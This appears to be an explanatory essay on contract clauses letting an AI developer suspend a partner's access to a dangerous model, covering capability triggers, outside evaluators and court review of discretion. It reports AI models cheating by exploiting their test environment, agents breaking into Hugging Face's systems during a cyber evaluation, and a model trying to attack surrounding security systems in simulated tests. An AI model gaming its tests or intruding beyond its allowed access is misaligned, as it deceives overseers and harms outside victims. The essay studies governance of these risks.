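No way of scoring cheating is obviously the best measure of danger. If METR counts cheating as failure, a model that is good at exploiting its test environment looks weaker than it is, even though people worry about a similar skill being used in cyberattacks, but counting cheating as success credits the model with long tasks it never did. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI capabilities.

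A lower trigger, such as 10 hours, would have avoided this dispute, since all three estimates exceed it. The parties could also use the bottom of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. Sol would then not have met a 40-hour trigger under either scoring for which METR gave an interval. D would still have some influence over the result, because METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

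P might not see the result of an outside test. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. If P wants to rely on an outside test, the contract should entitle P to receive the result directly.

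The second example comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development), which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

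Under a trigger of "half of attempts", the earlier checkpoint would have stayed available and the later one would have met the trigger, though both had the same name. Some of the difference could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 50% will score below five in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. More attempts would help with models clearly above or below the threshold, but not with one close to it. The later checkpoint probably was better, because it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

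The contract would also have to fix how much computing the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so the earlier checkpoint might have passed five with a higher one. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

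Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who doubt that such scores predict harm well. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is limited evidence against setting a trigger too low, because the model's safeguards may have worked or attackers may have needed more time.

Tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower cyber tests, with a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI is now building harder ones. A test that D and P chose when they signed a five-year contract might be useless by the third year.

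### Incidents

An incident is the hardest of these events to dismiss as speculation. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks afterwards, and gave the incident and the early evidence on Astra as its reasons for strengthening safeguards across training.

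The incident also shows that a danger threshold can miss a dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had assessed Sol as High, and Astra was the first model it designated Critical, so a clause triggered by a Critical designation would have covered neither model.

An incident trigger has the opposite gap. Astra is more capable than Sol but took no part in the break-in, so a trigger limited to the models involved would not have covered it. Excluding Astra might have been right. OpenAI later ran tests that simulated the evaluation and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But a malicious user could still direct Astra's greater skill at a target, so its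 good behaviour in these tests removes only part of the danger.

The parties could extend the trigger to all of D's models, but a single event would then allow D to withdraw everything it supplies. P would also have a reason to keep quiet about misuse by its own customers if reporting it could mean losing access to the model. An incident trigger also takes effect only after the first victim has been harmed. An incident is more useful as evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than as the only trigger.

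### Fixing the framework or following its changes

A contract that refers to a safety framework needs to identify the document and the version. OpenAI (2026) has published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, so "OpenAI's safety framework" could now mean either document. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in under five months, from version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, on 24 February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July. Both companies describe their frameworks as living documents.

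If the contract follows the framework as amended, D can change the trigger by editing its own policy. Anthropic, for example, changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the new wording, which requires a model to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace its leading specialist might have reached CB-2 in February but not in June. The new wording is broader in another respect, because it drops the comparison with COVID-19 and requires only the potential for catastrophic harm.

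Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and believed that its earlier arguments about why models fell short of the threshold would still hold. That may be true of the models it had tested, but a partner whose access depended on the definition would have no reason to take the developer's word for it.

Tying the clause to the framework as it stood at signature protects P from such changes, but it also preserves mistakes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1, about five weeks later. A contract signed between the two versions would have kept the ambiguity for its full term.

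A fixed framework can also refer to dangers that the developer no longer measures. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. A partner's contract from 2024 might still have had a trigger for persuasion, but OpenAI would have had little reason to keep running the tests needed to apply it.

Competitors can affect the outcome under either approach. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. If D's framework had a similar provision, a careless rival could lower the standard that P's service has to meet, even if nobody amended the text.

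The best compromise is probably to fix the description of the danger in the contract and let the tests for it change. The best way to detect a dangerous capability may change in five months, but the definition of severe harm should stay much the same for five years.

### A trigger for the invented agreement

D and P's invented agreement could contain the following text. The "Decision-Maker" is a blank for the parties to fill.

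> (1) A Trigger occurs when the Decision-Maker determines in writing that (a) the Model, tested without its safeguards, can find previously unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software and turn them into working attacks with little or no expert help, and (b) the safeguards on P's service do not reduce the risk of Severe Harm to the level that D requires for its other customers. (2) A Provisional Trigger occurs when the Decision-Maker determines in writing that a Schedule 2 test or a Serious Incident provides specific evidence that both (a) and (b) may be true. A Provisional Trigger lapses after 30 days unless a Trigger occurs first. A Serious Incident occurs when any of D's models breaks into an outsider's systems. (3) "Model" means the exact version that P receives. D must run the Schedule 2 tests on each new version before supplying it, and must give P the results. (4) Schedule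 1 defines Severe Harm in the words of D's safety framework at signature. Later amendments to the framework change Schedule 1 only if P agrees in writing. D may replace a Schedule 2 test on 60 days' notice if it uses the new test for all its customers.

"Determines in writing" gives the trigger a date that both companies can prove. The clause says "tested without its safeguards" because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and a user may find a way past the refusals. This wording also covers a model that comes in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. They would get the same result under part (a) but might get different results under part (b).

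The wording about flaws and attacks comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold, with two changes. It says "widely used" instead of "many" critical systems, so that nobody has to count them, and "little or no expert help" instead of "without human intervention", because D's model needs a little help. The resulting threshold is somewhere between High and Critical. P's lawyers would reasonably want examples of "widely used, well-defended software" in Schedule 2.

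Under part (b), D cannot withdraw a model merely because it is powerful. The wording "the level that D requires for its other customers" stops D from demanding safeguards from P that it doesn't demand when it sells the same model directly. This protection is weak if D has no other customers for the model, or only a few that it has vetted.

The Provisional Trigger lets D act on early evidence, as OpenAI did on 7 August. Its 30-day period is slightly longer than the 25 days OpenAI took to reach a firm conclusion about Astra. Because the trigger requires "specific evidence", D can't rely on its own failure to test. The incident can involve "any of D's models" because a break-in by one model may be a warning about a more capable one. D still needs evidence about the Model itself.

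"The exact version" means that a result for one checkpoint does not apply to the next, so D has to test again. Schedule 2 would name each test, the passing score, the number of attempts, the token budget and how cheating is treated. Where different scoring methods give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the schedule could allow the result to support only a Provisional Trigger.

Paragraph 4 keeps the definition of severe harm fixed but allows the tests for it to improve. The notice period gives P time to object if D chooses a test to suit itself. D is less likely to choose such a test if it could also lose all its other customers under the same test.

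## Choosing who judges that the trigger has occurred

Developer D and cloud company P still have to name a Decision-Maker in the clause they are drafting for their hypothetical agreement. They could choose D's management or board, a board with members from both companies, a panel of experts they both accept, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a public institute such as AISI. The table compares these candidates on what they know, what they stand to gain or lose, how fast they can act and who can remove them.

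| Decision-maker | What does it know? | What does it gain or lose? | How fast can it act? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | Nearly everything the developer knows | The developer's revenue, and often the value of its own shares | Hours or days | The developer's board |
| Developer's board | What management reports to it | Less personally, but it has duties to the developer | Days | Whoever appoints the directors, sometimes under pressure from investors |
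| Joint board | What each company shares with the other | Each side protects its own company's revenue | Days if the two sides agree; otherwise it may deadlock | Each company replaces its own members |
| Expert panel | What the companies show it | Fees and reputation | Weeks, or longer if nobody has appointed it yet | Both companies together, if the contract requires that |
| Outside evaluator | A lot, if it already works inside the developer | Fees and future access to the developer's models | Days or weeks | The developer, by ending its access, unless the contract forbids that |
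| Public institute | Results of its own tests | No revenue, but its government has aims of its own | Weeks | Its government, though the developer can stop cooperating |

Management usually knows much more than the board. GeekWire reported from depositions that two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman considered ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology. The framework OpenAI introduced in December 2023 partly addressed this problem by having an advisory group send its safety reports to management and the board at the same time. Management would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision, according to ETV Bharat.

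A board may also depend on the partner. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its executives screened candidates for it after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman texted to ask whether one person would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another "strong no". If P were also a large investor in D, naming D's board in the clause could give P some influence over who decides.

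An expert panel, the option Microsoft and OpenAI chose in October 2025, can be free of both companies' commercial interests, but its members have other jobs and would start with little knowledge of the model.

Public institutes test models regularly, but only with developers' consent. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. McCann (2026) reported in *The New Standard* that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to similar testing in May 2026. D and P could name AISI as the judge in their contract, but AISI would be free to refuse.

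An institute may also lack the evidence it needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch. AISI could not properly test the final version to check this. Part (b) of the invented trigger depends on whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, which a decision-maker in AISI's position could not have determined.

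### D's conflict of interest

Suppose, as an illustration, that over the next three months D's flaw-finding model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that does $200 billion in damage, and that suspending the model would prevent the attack. The expected loss is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion. A three-month suspension would cost D $1 billion, a quarter of P's annual payments to it. On these two figures alone, D should suspend the model.

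But most of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and other outsiders. If D bears 5% of it, through lawsuits and lost business, D's own expected loss is only $0.2 billion, so D is $0.8 billion better off leaving the model on sale. A suspension would save D money only if D bore more than 25% of the damage.

More generally, D gains from suspending only if

> D's share of the damage × probability of the attack × total damage > cost of the suspension.

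With a 5% share, D would suspend the model only if the probability of an attack exceeded 10%. Someone who counted all the damage would suspend it above 0.5%. Between those two probabilities, D has a financial reason to find that the trigger has not occurred.

D's share may also shrink as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. But D's managers may care about the victims, or fear that a disaster would end the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 at their own expense, so the calculation does not predict every decision. It still gives P and the public a reason not to rely on D's goodwill.

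D can also gain by declaring a danger that does not exist. Suppose D has promised P computing capacity at a fixed price, and a determination would release D from that promise. If the release is worth $3 billion to D, D gains $2 billion even after losing $1 billion in payments from P. P could sue, but it would have to argue, perhaps years later, about technical evidence that D holds.

P would be no better as the sole judge, because it earns money by reselling the model and would bear only part of the damage. A joint board that needs votes from both companies would stop D's false declaration, since P would vote against it. But such a board would also make a justified suspension less likely, because either company could block the suspension. If one company's vote were enough, D could make the false declaration on its own.

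### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a contract about who would control AGI, five years before Microsoft and OpenAI signed theirs. The evidence comes from an article in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist. According to 9to5Google's account of the article, a person familiar with the deal described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that the two companies signed in the year before the purchase. The agreement would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created.

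Futurism, summarising the same article, wrote that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. If so, the board had the developer's knowledge and could have acted quickly. It also had an interest in the outcome, because finding that a system was AGI would have kept it under the founders' control.

The arrangement was also weak because Google owned DeepMind. If Google had ignored the agreement, DeepMind's managers would have had to enforce it against the company that employed them and paid for their computers. In the invented agreement, P does not own D, so D could at least go to court without P's permission.

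Neither company appears to have announced any decision by the ethics board, and it is unclear whether the agreement is still in force. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research groups to form Google DeepMind, whose *Responsibility & Safety* describes two internal councils. The company's chief operating officer and vice-president for responsibility lead one, which reviews research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and now the company's chief AGI scientist, leads the other, on AGI safety. All three are executives of the company whose work they review.

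### The joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board came closer to a working decision-maker. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. The companies agreed capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before it was first released or used in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. The first model to reach a threshold was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In October 2023 OpenAI described the board as approving decisions "by either party" to deploy models above a threshold. The board had no say over whether to train a model.

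The board therefore judged capability well below the level of AGI and bound the partner as well as the developer, two features that D and P might want. The companies' descriptions do not cover how the board voted or what happened if its two sides disagreed.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without the board's clearance. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, their investigation, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, found that Microsoft quietly ran the test on Bing users in India in 2022, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Windows Central adds that Altman reportedly did not share what he knew about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

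If the report is right, Microsoft ignored the board because it wanted to try the product. Microsoft evidently had a form of GPT-4 that it could connect to Bing, so the board could not physically prevent the test by withholding approval. In the invented agreement, P would find it harder to test without approval because it has only hosted access. The episode also suggests that a joint board needs its own way of learning what each company has deployed, so that it doesn't depend on reports from the people it is supposed to control.

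### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer's offices and computer systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving such evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two days later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that laboratories had discussed the idea for years but had not settled several matters, including how to find a neutral third party (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

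Finding a neutral evaluator was difficult from the start. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

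Anthropic went further with METR in October, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to the same article.

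METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published reviews of two other parts of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. In late September it published principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI tied the programme to the voluntary accord on safety controls it had signed at the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety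 agreement with four firms*.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which departs from what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the developer would be a poor choice to decide a dispute worth billions to that developer.

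Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. Transluce staff were to spend six weeks, from early December, examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Transluce wrote that the arrangement was not comparable to "employee-level" access.

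Critics thought that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could choose which staff some assessors spoke to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read employees' internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

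CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on handling confidential information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dismissals may be less willing to tell an evaluator about a dangerous result.

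Neither company's announced terms give an evaluator the power to stop a release, suspend a customer's access or make a determination under a partner's contract. The evaluators can investigate, publish within limits and complain. The complete agreements are not public, but Transluce described its conditions in detail and would have had good reason to mention such a power. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee comes closest to a decision-making body in the arrangement. It belongs to the foundation, and Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the commitments under which the foundation kept control over safety decisions.

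### Should the decision stay with the developer?

D's lawyers could make a good case for letting D decide. Its engineers built the model, ran the tests and know which results are reliable. D can also act quickly, as OpenAI did over Astra in August.

Outsiders have struggled to match this. Mother Jones reported that three researchers from METR and another non-profit, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had two days on site at first and eventually six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If D had to wait for an investigation like that before suspending its model, an attack might happen first.

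D also has a reason to limit who sees its evidence. A report that proves a model can break into well-defended software may contain working instructions for doing so. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believed neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator that held D's unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

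The developer's ability to act quickly justifies letting it suspend the model first. It doesn't justify letting the developer decide alone whether the suspension continues for months, since by then an outsider has had time to examine the evidence. If the developer has a financial reason to do nothing, its speed doesn't help, and someone else must be able to act.

Outsiders know less partly because the developer chooses how much access to give them, so the argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks. Anthropic gave METR much broader access than OpenAI gave its assessors a month later. An evaluator already working inside D when a warning arrives would not have to spend its first week learning how D's tests work. It would still know less than D's engineers, but the engineers could explain the results to it.

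Confidentiality is a reason to limit what a decision-maker publishes more than what it sees. Transluce's full findings go to a committee, while the public will get a redacted version. A decision-maker under the invented agreement could examine everything on D's computers and give P only its conclusion and a summary. P would have to trust the decision-maker, but that is easier than trusting D, which has $1 billion or more at stake.

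It is probably best to let D impose a short suspension and have an embedded evaluator make the final determination. The evaluator must also be able to start the process itself, because D might say nothing. In the illustrative case, even a 30-day suspension would cost D about $330 million, more than the $200 million it expects to lose from leaving the model on sale for three months.

### The decision-maker in the invented agreement

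D and P could fill the blank in their invented agreement with the following text.

> (5) D's head of safety is the Decision-Maker for a Provisional Trigger. The Evaluator named in Schedule 3 is the Decision-Maker for a Trigger and may also declare a Provisional Trigger. (6) Throughout the contract, D must give the Evaluator access on D's premises to all test results, to the staff who work on the Model, and to the Model itself, with and without the safeguards used on P's service. D must not penalise anyone for answering the Evaluator's questions. (7) The Evaluator must decide within 30 days of a Provisional Trigger. If the Evaluator declared the Provisional Trigger, days on which D breaches paragraph 6 do not count towards the 30 days here or in paragraph 2. D may not declare a second Provisional Trigger on the same evidence. (8) D and P each pay half of the Evaluator's fee, a year in advance,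 whatever it decides. The Evaluator may do no other paid work for either company. D and P may replace it only by written agreement, and not during a Provisional Trigger. If it resigns, the reserve named in Schedule 3 replaces it. (9) The Evaluator must send D and P its decision and a summary of its reasons, without details that would help an attacker or reveal D's trade secrets. Neither company may sue the Evaluator over a decision made honestly.

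D's head of safety can act within hours under paragraph 5, and a false declaration would gain D at most 30 days before the Evaluator decided. Paragraph 6 gives the Evaluator the version with P's safeguards, which it needs as evidence for part (b) of the trigger. The ban on penalties covers only employees' answers to the Evaluator, so it does not let them give secrets to anyone else.

The rule in paragraph 7 about lost days applies only when the Evaluator started the process. D may then want the suspension to end, and without the rule it could refuse to cooperate until the 30 days ran out. If D had started the process to escape its obligations, it would want the suspension to continue, and pausing the 30-day count would reward it for withholding evidence.

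Paragraph 8 stops D from dismissing an Evaluator that is about to rule against it. The companies choose a reserve when they sign because they would be unlikely to agree on one during a dispute. The ban applies only to paid work, so the Evaluator could still publish unpaid assessments of D's models, as Transluce does of OpenAI's. Few organisations have the necessary skill, and a complete ban on other contact with D might exclude all of them.

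Without the protection in paragraph 9, a small non-profit would probably refuse the job. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. P pays D that much in less than a week, so a single lawsuit over a wrongful suspension could bankrupt the Evaluator. The protection would leave P with no claim against an Evaluator that was honest but careless, so P's lawyers might ask for a second opinion from the reserve whenever a suspension lasts longer than three months.

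## Wording the developer's discretion so that it survives in court

Developer D and cloud company P have agreed who decides that a model is dangerous, but not what standard the decision must meet. If P thinks a suspension was mistaken, or that D used safety as an excuse, P can go to a court or an arbitrator, and the outcome may depend on a few words in the contract. The contract could let D suspend "in its sole discretion", when D believes "in good faith" that the trigger has occurred, or when D "reasonably determines" that it has. It could also set an objective test, which requires the trigger to have in fact occurred, whatever D believes.

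An invented dispute shows the difference. Assume for simplicity that the trigger for suspension is the flaw-finding model's ability to complete a particular simulated attack at least half the time. Halfway through the second year, D asks P to pay $5 billion a year instead of $4 billion. Two weeks later, D's head of safety suspends the model because it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. P's expert repeats the test with the same settings, and the model succeeds in 4 of 10. P's lawyers also obtain an email in which D's head of sales told the head of safety that "a pause now would help us on price".

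A party denied access could claim that the developer's finding of danger was wrong, that it was a pretext, or both. These are separate claims, because a developer can be honestly mistaken about the danger, or right about it while also wanting more money. The trial will be mostly about the model if the contract requires the developer to be right, and mostly about evidence of what the developer believed, such as its emails, if the contract requires it to be honest.

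### "Sole discretion" and illusory promises

"Sole discretion" gives D the most freedom, but it could make the contract unenforceable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, words are not a promise if they leave performance entirely to the speaker. Lawyers call such words an illusory promise. If D could stop supplying every model whenever it liked, P could argue that D had promised nothing and that P therefore owed nothing in return.

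When a contract depends on one party's judgement, courts often uphold it by adding a duty to judge honestly. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants on leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never been bound. The Supreme Court of California enforced the contract, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith.

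A Californian court may decline to require good faith in the use of a discretion if the contract is binding without that requirement. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company could market early recordings by Tom Waits or choose not to. The Court of Appeal refused to require good faith in that choice because the company had guaranteed a minimum payment, which made the contract binding anyway. D has promised P a whole range of models for five years, so D could reserve sole discretion over dangerous ones without making the contract illusory. A Californian court might then let D withdraw the flaw-finding model for any reason, including price.

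P would be safer in Delaware or New York. Courts there imply a duty of good faith in every contract, but they use it to fill gaps, not to override express terms. In *Miller v. HCP Trumpet Investments* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected an investor's claim but stated that "sole discretion" does not release a board from that duty. New York's highest court has held that a party with discretion promises not to use it arbitrarily or irrationally, though New York judges have sometimes enforced "sole discretion" literally. In all three states P would have to prove that D misused its discretion, and the email would be P's best evidence.

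### Honest belief and reasonable belief

Section 228 of the Restatement covers satisfaction clauses, under which one side's duty depends on its own satisfaction with something. Courts should prefer to read such a clause as requiring reasonable satisfaction if it is practicable to work out whether a reasonable person in that position would be satisfied. They accept an honest but unreasonable judgement only if the contract leaves no doubt that honesty is enough. In the usual example, the preference applies to a contract for a machine, because people can check whether it works, but not to one for a portrait, which is a matter of taste.

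Judging whether a model is dangerous is closer to judging a machine, because experts can test the model and compare results. D could reply that its safety decisions involve much overall judgement, as OpenAI's do under its framework. If D wants honesty to be enough, the clause should say so, for instance with "honestly believes, whether or not the belief is reasonable". A vaguer phrase such as "if D is satisfied" may hold D to the stricter standard of reasonableness.

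Even an honesty standard limits the developer's discretion somewhat. Warner Bros. had a contract with the director Sondra Locke that let it turn down her film projects. In *Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997), a California appeal court sent her claim to trial because there was evidence that the studio had decided to reject whatever she proposed. Warner was free to dislike her projects, but the dislike had to be genuine. If D's head of safety had decided on the suspension before seeing the test result, P could make the same argument.

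P would still have to prove it, because the email shows only that the head of sales wanted a pause, not that the head of safety acted on the suggestion. P's case would be stronger with evidence that D ran the test ahead of schedule, left the same model running for other customers, or offered to end the suspension in return for the higher price.

If the clause says "reasonably determines", the developer must also have decided sensibly on the evidence. The closest precedent is *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). After a student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, rose by 410 points between sittings, the company that ran the test suspected that somebody else had taken the second one. The contract let the company cancel doubtful scores but invited the student to send evidence. He sent medical records showing that he had been ill at the first sitting and statements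 that he had been in the room at the second. The company did not seriously consider what he sent, and New York's highest court held that this broke the contract.

The court ordered the company only to consider the evidence in good faith, not to release the score, so the new decision would be fairer but could still go against the student. D's suspension was probably reasonable on the day, because 6 of 10 was above the agreed mark. But once P sends its own result of 4 of 10, D would be foolish to ignore it. D could test again or explain why its own run was more reliable.

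### How English courts review a decision

English courts examine the quality of a decision even when the contract refers only to one side's opinion. The leading case is *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). JHA's *Supreme Court sets standard of review of contractual decisions* (2015) reports that Mr Braganza vanished from the ship he was working on, and his employer formed the opinion that he had killed himself, which would mean it owed his widow no death benefits. The trial judge thought it was really uncertain whether the death had been an accident. The widow won in the Supreme Court by three votes to two.

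*Controlling contractual discretions* (Foxton, 2018) explains that the duties English courts imply include honesty and rationality. Rationality is less demanding than reasonableness. *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (St John's Chambers, 2018) quotes Lord Sumption's distinction between reasonableness, which is an external standard for the outcome, and rationality, which concerns how the decision-maker reached it. Rationality requires "some logical connection between the evidence and the ostensible reasons". According to Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, *Braganza* was new because the court reviewed the process as well as the result.

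P's lawyers would therefore want to know what the head of safety had read before deciding. RPC's *Supreme Court clarifies the limits on contractual discretion* notes that comments by the majority also call for more cogent evidence for less likely findings. Lord Neuberger, one of two judges who disagreed, thought the employer's reasons sufficiently cogent, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. The link between likelihood and evidence might help D now that several models have shown serious cyber skills, since a finding that another model has them is no longer very surprising. A finding that a small, cheap model had overtaken all of them would need better evidence.

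English judges scrutinise a decision most closely when the party making it has both a conflict of interest and more power than the other side, according to Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion*. D has a conflict, because the suspension could help its price negotiations. The imbalance of power is less clear, because P is a large company with good lawyers but depends on D for access to the unsafeguarded model. English courts are much less willing to review the use of a plain right, such as a right to end the contract on 90 days' notice, because using it requires no finding.

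### An objective test

Under an objective test, D loses if the model falls short of the trigger, even if D honestly believed otherwise. Merger disputes are the best guide to how a court would run such a trial. A buyer can often withdraw from a merger if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect", meaning serious and lasting damage to its business. Like D, the buyer claims that a bad event has released it from an expensive promise.

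In April 2017 the German company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. In the next two quarters Akorn's operating income was 84% and 89% lower than a year earlier, and then the company made a loss. Anonymous letters alleged that Akorn had broken drug regulators' rules on data. Fresenius investigated, found pervasive problems, and ended the agreement in April 2018. Akorn sued to force the purchase. After a five-day trial with seven expert witnesses, Laster (2018), in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, ruled for Fresenius. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the ruling. According to Mondaq's *Significant 2018 Decisions Affecting Private Company M&A*, it was the first Delaware merger decision to uphold a buyer's termination on this ground.

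Fresenius had to prove the facts behind its right to terminate by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they were more likely true than not. Laster described this as a "heavy burden" for a buyer because the damage must last for years rather than months. He cited an earlier case about the meat company IBP, where even a 64% fall in one quarter's earnings was not enough, because the industry was cyclical and the company was already recovering.

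Akorn argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal. Laster found some evidence for this, but he ruled for Fresenius because Akorn's business had in fact declined and its statements about compliance were false. Under an objective test, a mixed motive does not defeat a well-founded claim. Fresenius also acted as though it believed its claims. It asked Akorn for explanations, hired experts to investigate, kept working on the merger in the meantime, and offered Akorn more time. In earlier cases, judges had criticised buyers who went to court without first consulting the seller and didn't seem to believe their own claims.

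D should not copy the merger wording, though. If the contract required a "material adverse safety event", P could argue that the danger must last for years, and D might lose even if a model was dangerous for the three months D needed to build better safeguards. The merger agreement also excluded industry-wide problems, unless they harmed Akorn disproportionately. P might ask for a similar exclusion, which would prevent D from suspending a model because of a skill that every rival's model also had.

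In the invented dispute, an objective test would probably defeat D. If we start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, D's result alone gives a 73% chance that the model's true rate is at least half, and P's result alone gives 27%. The two tests together produced 10 successes in 20 attempts, which gives a chance of exactly 50%. That isn't "more likely than not", so D, which has the burden of proof, would lose.

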